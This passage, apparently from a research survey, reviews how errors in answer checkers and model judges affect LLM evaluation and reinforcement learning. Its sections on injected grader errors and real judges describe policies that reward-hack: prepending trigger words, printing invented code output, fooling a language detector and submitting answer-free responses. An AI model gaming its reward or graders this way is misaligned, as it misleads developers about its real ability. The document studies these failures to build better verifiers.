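A grader's error rate may also depend on the ability of the model being graded. Gupta and Joshi describe a reference-free grader that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, presumably because strong models make more convincing mistakes. The grader also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and less than 1% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Such a grader would make strong models look better than they are on easy questions and could make any model look worse than it is on hard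 ones. Calibration labels from last year's model would not help correct this year's score.

### Answers whose correct verdict is known in advance

Xin's audit, published in September 2026, avoids human judgment by using a program to rewrite reference answers. If the program changes `\frac{1}{2}` to `\dfrac{1}{2}`, which only makes the fraction print larger, a checker that rejects the result makes a false rejection. If the program adds 1 to the answer, a checker that accepts the result makes a false acceptance.

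Xin started with 4,990 reference answers. Of these, 2,990 came from existing mathematics datasets, and a program generated the other 2,000 because forms such as sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the real answers. Xin then applied 43 kinds of rewrite and ran four checkers, which produced 307,420 verdicts.

Two of the checkers were versions of Math-Verify, one with its default LaTeX reader and one restricted to plain expressions. The third was the string normalizer from the DeepSeekMath code. The fourth, a cascade, tried an exact match, then a numerical comparison with a tolerance of 0.01%, and finally symbolic algebra in SymPy. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of answers it was meant to handle, so a program that couldn't read boxed answers wasn't penalized for rejecting them.

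| Checker | Rewrites tested | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Same, without generated answers | Off-by-one answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath normalizer | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0% |
| cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 88.3% | 16.0% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 84.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 57.5% | 0% |

The two versions of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent rewrites, so readers of a paper that used Math-Verify need to know which version. The ranking of the checkers is less certain. The top two swap places when the generated answers are excluded, although Xin writes that the ranking stays the same.

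Trivial differences in whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the rejections by Math-Verify's LaTeX version and 74.1% of those by the plain version. Both accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a period or a line break followed. Xin concludes that simple text cleaning would fix more errors than better formula parsing.

That conclusion depends on the mix of tests. About half of the rewrites given to the LaTeX version changed only whitespace or punctuation, and it rejected 37.2% of these. It rejected sets at almost the same rate, 37.5%, but they accounted for only 3.8% of its failures because the audit included 634 set tests and 15,704 whitespace tests. On a benchmark made up mostly of sets, most of its failures would involve sets. The overall acceptance rates in the table also depend on the mix.

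The cascade, by contrast, never rejected an equivalent rewrite that it judged. The 12.7% it failed to accept were all cases in which it returned no verdict, including every set and every unreduced fraction. Most grading code would count these as wrong answers, but a developer who recorded them separately could send them to a second grader, as hybrid graders do with rejected answers.

The cascade was also the only checker that accepted answers off by one. It accepted 16.0% of them overall, rejecting all of them when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepting all of them at 10,000 or above, where a difference of 1 is at most 0.01%. This fault would never appear on a benchmark of small whole numbers, but in training on counting problems with large answers, a policy that was regularly off by one would earn full reward.

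Xin also tested formats that checkers treat differently by design, but left these out of the error rates. The normalizer rejected every boxed answer, while Math-Verify's LaTeX version accepted 75%. When "The answer is" came before the answer, the three checkers Xin compared accepted between 28% and 49%. Other software usually extracts the answer before these programs receive it, so the figures apply when that step fails or a developer leaves it out.

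Some papers on other subjects now include smaller tests of this kind, but the results can be less reassuring than they look. The grader in *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) accepted 247 of 248 correct inputs. Of these 248, 201 were unchanged reference answers, so only 47 tested whether the grader recognized a different form. The one it rejected was 25/2 written with extra parentheses. The test included no wrong answers, so a grader that accepted everything would have got a perfect score.

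*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a model judge on 473 cases of both kinds, including misprinted numbers, extra zeros, changed notation and blank answers. The judge's only errors were accepting three of the 100 blank answers. A 3% error rate on blanks hardly affects a benchmark on which models always answer, but it could matter in training, because a policy can easily learn to write nothing.

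Judges do much worse on wrong answers designed to fool them. Gupta and Joshi tested responses that were only a punctuation mark or a phrase that might introduce reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of these on average and GPT-4o accepted 15%. A judge can therefore agree with people on nearly all ordinary answers and still accept a response that contains no answer. Human grading of ordinary responses and tests with equivalent rewrites would not reveal this, because they don't include the text that triggers the error.

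### How constructed answers compare with real ones

Xin's audit can't show how often these errors occur in practice, because models don't produce each kind of rewrite equally often. A second paper by Xin gives some idea. It applied four rule-based checkers to the groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B described in the previous section. The strictest required identical strings. The most flexible allowed a numerical tolerance, converted fractions and percentages, and ignored the order of items in lists.

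The strictest checker rewarded 24.7% of responses and the most flexible rewarded 26.3%. Switching between them changed the sign of at least one response's advantage in 0.83% of groups. These aren't the same four checkers as in the audit, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 49.9% disagreement there. Still, they suggest that most of this model's answers were in a form almost any checker can read.

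That may not hold for other subjects or models. For example, some rule-based checkers in the survey by Gupta and Joshi accepted around 90% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science.

Two people also labeled 5,556 of the responses, so Xin could compare the checkers' verdicts with theirs. The sample deliberately includes many unusual answers and many on which the checkers disagreed, so error rates are higher than on ordinary responses. Exact string matching was right on 76% of the sample, and a version that first cleaned up spaces and LaTeX commands was right on 90%. CompassVerifier-3B, a trained verifier, was right on 95% of the 2,367 responses it graded.

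No grader was best for every kind of answer. Comparing numbers gave the right verdict on every answer with a unit, while exact matching was right on 60% of them. On answers that ended in a period, comparing numbers was right 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the trained verifier.

Xin tried choosing the best grader for each kind of answer and got 97% accuracy on the 56% of responses this method covered. That figure is probably too high, because Xin chose the graders with the same labels used to measure their accuracy. The two people who labeled the responses had unusually high agreement, matching on all 200 that they both graded, but Xin warns that they may have shared the same habits in doubtful cases.

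### Re-grading results, and the rules now in use

Replacing a faulty checker can change a ranking, as happened when Hugging Face re-scored its leaderboard. Gupta and Joshi note that changing only how the program extracts answers can move a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points. Replacing one adequate grader with another usually matters much less. Chandak and colleagues graded the same responses with DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B in turn, and found no statistically significant changes in the ranking of models. They also saw no sign that these judges favored their own answers. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* re-graded all 804 outputs after the parser was updated, and no verdicts changed.

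Results changed more when Chandak and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options and had a judge compare free-form answers with the reference answer. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best of the 17 models scored about 60%. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the rankings, while Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 fell.

This measures more than grading, because answering without options is a different task. Multiple-choice questions avoid the need to judge whether two answers are the same, but models can exploit clues in the options. A small model trained to pick the right option without seeing the question reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. Free answers didn't cost more to evaluate, because models wrote longer responses when given options, which offset the cost of the judge.

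Benchmarks increasingly publish the instructions they give to judges, and these differ on basic points. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) tells the judge to ignore missing units and to compare two decimals at the precision of the shorter one. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) asks for strictness about numbers and signs but accepts unsimplified forms. Followed literally, the published rules give these verdicts:

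| Grading instructions | Reference 3.14, answer 3.1 | Reference 412, answer 413 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | reject | reject |
| Chandak and colleagues | reject | accept |
| *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* | accept | reject |
| *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* | reject | reject |

Each rule may suit its own benchmark, but even a judge that follows its instructions perfectly would give different verdicts on the same answers under different rules. Its accuracy on one benchmark therefore may not carry over to another.

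### Errors that occur together

Adding more verdicts helps only if their errors are at least partly independent. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes. If k verdicts have errors with an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Within a training group, the k verdicts come from one checker on several responses to the same question. With eight responses and Xin's estimate of 0.53, the result is the 1.7 given in the previous section. A partial run with a larger Qwen model gave a correlation of 0.66, or 1.4 effective verdicts, but Xin treats this as preliminary because the run was incomplete and the model's weights were compressed.

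The errors that clustered within groups involved different kinds of answers from those that dominated the first audit. The within-group correlation was 0.69 for errors involving square roots, but only 0.09 for those involving trailing spaces. A question whose answer is a square root causes the same difficulty in all eight responses, while a stray space tends to affect only one.

This estimate has another problem besides the effect of question difficulty. Xin computed it from the checkers' verdicts and the reference answers, without the human labels, and doesn't explain how to tell a checker's error from a wrong answer by the model. If the calculation counted some correct rejections as errors, part of the correlation would come from questions that the model always gets wrong.

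The same formula applies when several judges vote on one item. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on natural language inference, the task used in entailment clustering. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

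On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time on the main dataset. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct labels. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

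Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so a third of each sample was highly ambiguous. Part of the correlation could come from models interpreting ambiguous items the same way as each other, but differently from most people. But difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only a small part of the shortfall on the main dataset.

Choosing different kinds of judges may help more than adding similar ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured judges' errors on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading commercial models from different companies, about the same as between different versions of Gemini. The commercial models shared fewer errors with open-weight judges. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six commercial ones doubled the effective number of votes on one dataset,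 from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised it from 2.0 to 3.1 on another.

Neither study tested judges that compare an answer with a reference, and judges may share fewer mistakes on that task. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), three judges compared answers about medical images with reference answers, and an expert agreed with 69 of 70 unanimous verdicts.

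## Training experiments with errors put in on purpose

A policy's outputs change during training, so a grader's error rate on fixed outputs doesn't show what the policy will learn from the errors. To find out, researchers choose a task with a grader they trust, corrupt its verdicts in a known way, and train the policy with the corrupted verdicts as rewards. They keep using the original verdicts to measure true accuracy. If the reward rises while true accuracy stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the errors.

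### Flipping verdicts at random

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a randomly chosen share f of questions, they reversed the verdict on every response. This makes both error rates f, so J is 1 − 2f. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm that compares each reward with a second trained model's prediction rather than with the group's average.

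On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model's highest score at any point in training was 75.9% without flips and 72.0% with 40% of questions flipped. Using the highest score tends to favor runs whose accuracy fluctuates. Training failed when 50% of questions were flipped, where J is zero.

The result also depended on the model. Qwen-2.5-3B still learned with 40% flips, only more slowly, but Llama-3.1-8B dropped to zero on MATH-500 with 30%. J is still 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning, which also gave it much lower scores without any flips.

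Rad and colleagues tested their theory on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote computer programs. As predicted, the model learned nothing at J = 0 and got worse when J was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the model finished at 16.0% if most errors were false rejections and 14.6% if most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% for a correct grader. Since the model started at about 13%, both runs made less than half the progress of the run with the correct grader.

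Random flips can do much more harm in other setups. Gupta and Joshi report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in the experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues. Those experiments used a fixed training time and a KL penalty but no clipping, a common limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the setup may explain part of the loss.

### Why it matters which verdicts flip together

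Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single responses to do little beyond slowing training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that single flips do more damage. They trained models on 374 short programming problems, each with three unit tests, which run the program and check its result. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a small penalty for leaving out the code block. They then reversed 10% of the test results in four ways:

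| Results that flip together | Qwen3 8B, best score | GLM4 9B, best score |
|---|---|---|
| none (correct grader) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| all results for a question | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| one test, for every response | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| all tests, for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so small differences mean little. But the algebra of GRPO gives a reason for the general pattern. If every verdict in a group flips, each reward r becomes 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged. With a share f of groups flipped, the average advantage is

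$$(1-f)A_i+f(-A_i)=(1-2f)A_i$$

If all the verdicts are flipped in 10% of groups, the other 90% are entirely right, and the average signal keeps 80% of its strength. Flipping the verdicts on single responses at the same rate leaves at least one wrong verdict in 57% of groups of eight.

Suppose the policy gets one of eight responses right. The correct response should have an advantage of +2.65, but if the grader also accepts one wrong response, both get +1.73. If all eight responses are wrong, a correct grader gives them equal rewards, so the group has no effect on training. The same is true if the grader wrongly accepts all eight. If it wrongly accepts only one, that response gets an advantage of +2.65. This argument depends on GRPO's group average, so it doesn't apply directly to the PPO runs of Lv and colleagues.

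Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of the clean run for rates up to 20%, 2 points below it at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. Each setting had only a few runs, and the 95% interval at 20% extends from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. They also drew new flips each time a question came up, so an error on one pass could cancel out on the next, whereas a checker that can't parse answers written as intervals makes the same mistake every time.

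Errors made by a model can be much more harmful. When a small Qwen model predicted the test results instead, the policy's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the reward from the judge kept rising.

### Errors that a policy can learn

A policy can't learn to trigger a random flip, because nothing in the response predicts it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random flips with systematic errors, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generates the questions and their exact answers, and it can produce enough of them that no question has to appear twice.

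They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used four responses to each of 64 new questions. The table shows the share of answers that were correct on 500 further sums:

| Error built into the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| none | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
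| rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| rejects responses with a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| accepts answers within 100% of the correct one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into three types. In a *delay*, accuracy lags behind the clean run but eventually reaches a similar level. In a *plateau*, it improves but levels off below the clean run. In a *collapse*, it falls, sometimes to almost zero. They classify the effect of random errors as a delay, although OLMo finished 13.5 points below the clean run when the grader rejected half of its correct answers.

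Systematic false rejections mostly caused delays too, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English, so ρ− was close to 1 at the start and almost no response earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A policy can't avoid rejection this way if the grader rejects every answer to a whole class of questions.

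False acceptances were more dangerous, but the two trigger words had different effects. The policy put "Certainly" at the start of otherwise normal solutions, and once every response contained it, all rewards were equal and learning stopped. With "python", the policy began writing Python code followed by a made-up output. It couldn't run the code, so the reward reinforced a way of answering that almost always gave the wrong number.

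### Nearly correct numbers

Accepting nearly correct numbers is the inserted error most like those a real answer checker makes. The sum above equals 79.637, and a tolerance of 10% accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. A policy can reach that range with rough arithmetic. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, so groups rarely contained both accepted and rejected responses, and training did little to push the policy to get the remaining digits right.

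Widening the tolerance to 100%, which accepts anything between zero and twice the correct answer, lowered final accuracy by only another 2 to 4 points. Accuracy still ended well above its starting level in both cases. But part of that gain may come from the answers becoming less random, since the untrained Qwen model already got 53% right when sampled at a lower temperature, which makes it favor its most likely words.

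Egashira and colleagues then removed half of the accepted range, leaving only the part above or below the correct answer. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided range pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. A policy whose answers are scattered gets the most reward by aiming for the middle of the accepted range, which is the correct answer only if the range extends equally in both directions.

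Much smaller tolerances also lowered accuracy when training started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy fell during training at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 0.01%, where it leveled off. Egashira and colleagues think this is because the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to improve it.

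One of the checkers in Xin's audit uses the same tolerance of 0.01%. It would accept 79.64 for the sum above, which means long decimal calculations carry the same risk as large counts.

### Why the initial error rate predicts so little

To find out when a trigger does harm, Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 more OLMo models, each with a grader that accepted any response containing a particular short phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of responses before training. They also worked out the advantage that a correct grader would have given each response. A phrase's *conditional advantage* is the average of these values over the responses that contain it. It is positive if responses with the phrase are better than average and negative if they are worse. Four of the phrases show how the outcomes differed:

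| Phrase | Responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases were about equally common, but training collapsed with the first and plateaued with the second, "to the result". When the first phrase was rewarded, the policy learned to repeat its instructions, which contained the phrase, without solving anything. Rewarding "to the result" did less harm because it occurs naturally in correct solutions ("add 740.756 to the result"). "Let me verify" was rarer and tended to appear with worse answers, so the policy stopped using it and training proceeded almost normally.

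The "reason step by" grader started with a J of roughly 0.87, yet the policy ended with 2% accuracy. OLMo reached 87% with a grader that had a J of only 0.5 because it accepted a random half of wrong answers. The grader that rejected English started with a J near zero but only delayed training.

Conditional advantage explains these outcomes better than J does, but it is hard to use as a warning because a developer would need correct verdicts and would have to know which phrase to look for. The outcome also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it.

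Using a correct grader every tenth step was mostly enough to turn plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse took one every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but combined it with correct arithmetic. The faulty grader then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the correct one.

### Wrong reference answers

In 2025, Shao and colleagues replaced the reference answers to a set of mathematics problems with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and trained the same model on them. Its MATH-500 accuracy was within 5% of the accuracy of a model trained on the original references, which suggested that the errors hardly mattered.

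Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. Some questions had more than one correct answer, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize the reference answer in a different notation. Because the checker wrongly rejected these answers, they ended up in a dataset meant to contain only errors.

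Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro to list every correct answer to each problem. They compared the "wrong" answers with these lists, using Math-Verify and then a model judge, and removed the 16.4% that matched. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the remaining 12,769 problems with wrong references than when trained with correct ones, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The average drop in accuracy across their benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong references to 9.8 points with 100%.

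A model trained with every reference wrong did better than the untrained model when each had a single attempt, although the theory predicts falling accuracy because J is negative for every question. Zhu and Kang found that rewarding any response with a boxed answer worked as well as using wrong references, or slightly better, so the gain probably came from habits such as following the format. When each model had several attempts, the one trained on wrong references solved fewer problems than the untrained one.

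The training reward did not show this problem. It was 149% higher on average with wrong references than with correct ones, because the wrong references were the model's own mistakes, which it could easily repeat.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a reference answer can influence training only if the policy sometimes produces it. Random numbers can still do harm, even if the policy produces them less often than plausible mistakes. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as references, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Occasional matches may have been enough to reward guessing a number instead of solving the problem.

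*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a milder result for Qwen models, which still improved on new questions when almost all their references were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards but did worse on new questions. Each wrong reference was the answer the grader had rejected most often among 96 samples. Some of those answers may also have been correct, since the paper had no second check like Zhu and Kang's.

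Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes that people had made. They took 600 examples of translating questions into database queries, a task where the grader compares the results of two queries, and found and corrected errors in 372 of them. They trained five models and found that accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original examples than with the corrected version. The models had 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, far more than those in most of these experiments.

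### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a grader errs, it is possible to adjust the training signal. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. According to Gupta and Joshi, they measured these error rates on MATH-500:

| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
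|---|---|---|---|
| rule-based checker | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| model judge | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |

Their *backward correction* needs both error rates. Its standard form rescales rewards in the same way as the correction by El Mansouri and colleagues. Its weakness is that dividing by a small J also magnifies random variation. At J = 0.2, it multiplies every difference in reward by five.

The *forward correction* needs only ρ−. One set of weights shows how this is possible. Give each accepted response a weight of ρ− and each rejected response a weight of −(1 − ρ−). The average weights are then

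$$\text{correct response: }(1-\rho^-)\rho^--\rho^-(1-\rho^-)=0$$

$$\text{wrong response: }\rho^+\rho^--(1-\rho^+)(1-\rho^-)=-J$$

On average, training leaves correct responses alone and makes wrong ones less likely, and this doesn't require knowing ρ+. To estimate ρ− during training, Cai and colleagues use a small model to recheck about 10% of the responses that the rule-based checker rejects.

When the grader rejected correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. The gains were smaller with real graders, which scored 1.2 to 2.8 points above a rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated error rates from a small labeled set and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with reward models. Egashira and colleagues argue that the correction by Cai and colleagues amounts to changing the learning rate. This fits the theory that random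 errors weaken the signal without changing its average direction.

Such a correction can't repair a wrong reference. If half of the references are wrong, the grader may reject half of the correct answers overall, but it rejects all of them on some questions and none on others. Rescaling every reward by the same rule doesn't identify the questions with wrong references. Even when Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates at 50% noise, it didn't consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. Neither did four other modified algorithms, and all five stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct references.

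### Gains from random rewards

Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, even though a reward that ignores the answer has a J of zero and should teach a policy nothing about correctness. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

Researchers disagree about why noisy and random rewards improve Qwen2.5's results. Shao and colleagues think clipping strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Another possible explanation is that the model had seen the test questions before. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that these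 gains don't transfer to Llama or OLMo.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that memorized questions can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. With random rewards, both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B improved on some logic tasks they were already good at, but Llama made no meaningful gains in mathematics. On this view, almost any reward can bring out an ability a model already has.

A rise in a Qwen model's score doesn't prove that it learned from the grader's verdicts. In one run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and gave 0.025 points for each of 40 phrases, such as "we know that", that appeared in the response. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 5% to a peak of 70.2%, then declined as the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space. Training with correct verdicts reached about 76%, 5.6 points above that peak. Flipping the verdicts on 40% of questions lowered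 the score by 3.8 points, to 72%. By this measure, the noisy run lost about two thirds of what the verdicts contributed, though the loss looks small when both scores are compared with the initial 5%.

The sums used by Egashira and colleagues largely avoid this problem. A model is unlikely to have memorized them, and the main results were similar for Qwen and OLMo, including a version of OLMo with 32 billion parameters.

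### "Good enough" and "destructive"

The measurements of Plesner and colleagues are compatible with those of Zhu and Kang, although the two papers' titles state opposite conclusions. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two by distinguishing types of error. Random flips in the grading of a question can cancel out over repeated passes, whereas a wrong reference answer pushes the policy in the same wrong direction every time.

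The titles also exaggerate the difference at low rates. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with 10% of references wrong, which is within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' results for flips. At 50%, wrong references do less harm than flipped verdicts, because a wrong reference rewards only one wrong answer to a question, while a flipped verdict rewards all of them. Whether losing a few points is acceptable depends on how much work it would take to fix the grader or the data.

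These experiments cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Rad et al. and Plesner et al. relied mainly on unit tests, which don't require judging whether two wordings mean the same thing.

Most experiments also insert one kind of error at a time, while a real checker makes several kinds. Egashira and colleagues tried a few combinations. In one, the grader rejected all answers in English and accepted any other response containing "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its training was only delayed, while OLMo's training collapsed.

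## Training runs with real answer checkers and model judges

Researchers who train with a real grader need a second, more trusted one to check whether answers become more accurate as the reward rises. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the second grader. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training questions, had the policy answer them, and compared the training grader's rewards with those GPT-4o would have given. Two people who graded 1,000 other answers agreed closely with GPT-4o (0.93 after correcting for chance).

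### Rechecking what the rules reject

Huang and colleagues tested their graders on fixed answers before any training. Their headline false rejection rate of 14% matches that of the weakest of their three answer checkers, which mostly compares strings. On answers from a strong reasoning model, averaged over four mathematics datasets, Math-Verify rejected 7% of correct answers and the Qwen checker rejected 8%. Math-Verify's rate was 5% on MATH, 12% on Skywork-OR1, a harder set, and 53% on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. False rejections were also more common for answers from stronger models, because these models solve questions with more complicated answers.

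A model that rechecks the rejected answers can recover some of the correct ones. On the DeepscaleR dataset, adding an untrained reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.5% to 96.8%. The share of accepted answers that were correct fell only from 99.5% to 98.6%.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using either Math-Verify alone or Math-Verify followed by one of several second-stage models. Each run took about three days on 32 GPUs. In the table, the two middle columns describe how the second-stage model judged a fixed set of answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The last three columns give the policy's score after training on each of three datasets. For the first two datasets, the score is an average over six mathematics benchmarks, and for the third it is the score on GPQA-Diamond.

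| Second stage | Accepted answers that were correct | Correct answers accepted | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (policy before training) | | | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| none | | | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| untrained 1.5B model | 68% | 49% | 57.3 | | |
| the same model, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 90% | 86% | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

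With rules alone, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training. Adding the untrained model raised the final score by 2.3 points and the training time by 25.7%, and training longer with rules alone didn't close the gap. The general-verifier, a model another group had trained for this task, also beat the rules on all three datasets. The gain was largest in general science, where the rules rejected correct answers most often, although the 3.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond is only about seven questions.

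The fine-tuned model did worse than its verdicts on fixed answers suggested. Huang and colleagues had trained it on about 20,000 examples selected to agree with GPT-4o, and it improved on both measures. But after about 450 steps on DeepscaleR, the reward it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's did not. GPT-4o's reward and benchmark accuracy then both fell steeply. The 55.6 in the table comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it does not reflect this collapse. On the other two datasets, the rewards diverged after about 400 and 200 steps, and the policy's best score was lower than with rules alone.

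Some judges accept responses that contain no answer, and policies have learned to produce such responses during training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten runs collapsed, mostly in this way.

Huang and colleagues suspect that a verifier is easier to exploit if it writes out its reasoning before the verdict, because the policy's text can then influence that reasoning. They tested this with xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict directly. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout the run. The policy reached 21.7% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 20.4% for the hybrid with the untrained model and 15.3% for rules alone. They therefore recommend verifiers that give their verdicts directly.

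This is reasonable advice, but it rests on one training run. The general-verifier also writes out its reasoning, and its runs showed no sign of exploitation. If five of ten runs can collapse, one run that doesn't is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

### What false rejections cost

Xu and colleagues studied the errors of one rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, in more detail. They took over 250,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math dataset and had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each one four times. The checker rejected 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer. The researchers counted a rejected response as correct if two language models both accepted it after comparing it with the reference answer.

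By this test, 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were correct. The researchers inspected 200 of them and found only one mistake. Their abstract incorrectly describes the 38.5% as a share of all the model's responses. The false rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejected, is much lower. There were about a million responses, so if nearly all had boxed answers and the accepted ones were correct, the rate was about 10%, close to the 10.4% that Cai and colleagues measured for their rule-based checker.

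The most common cause was ordinary language in one of the two answers. For example, one reference answer was "Any odd number of participants", and the model wrote "odd". Formatting differences, such as missing spaces or a different way of typing the degree sign, came second. Differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality, came third. A language model assigned these causes, so the order is less certain than the total.

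To see how these errors affect training, Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 hard questions and rechecked every response with the same two judges. About 20% of responses were correct but rejected. The share of questions with at least one such response grew during training, to 47% for one model and 51% for the other, probably because the models kept writing their answers in new ways.

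GRPO learns only from groups with both accepted and rejected responses. Early in training, the checker found no correct response in about 50% of groups, while the judges found none in 35%, so about 15% of groups contained a correct answer that the policy couldn't learn from. The gap narrowed later, so most of the harm came early, when correct answers were rare, and affected the hard questions that the policy had most to learn from.

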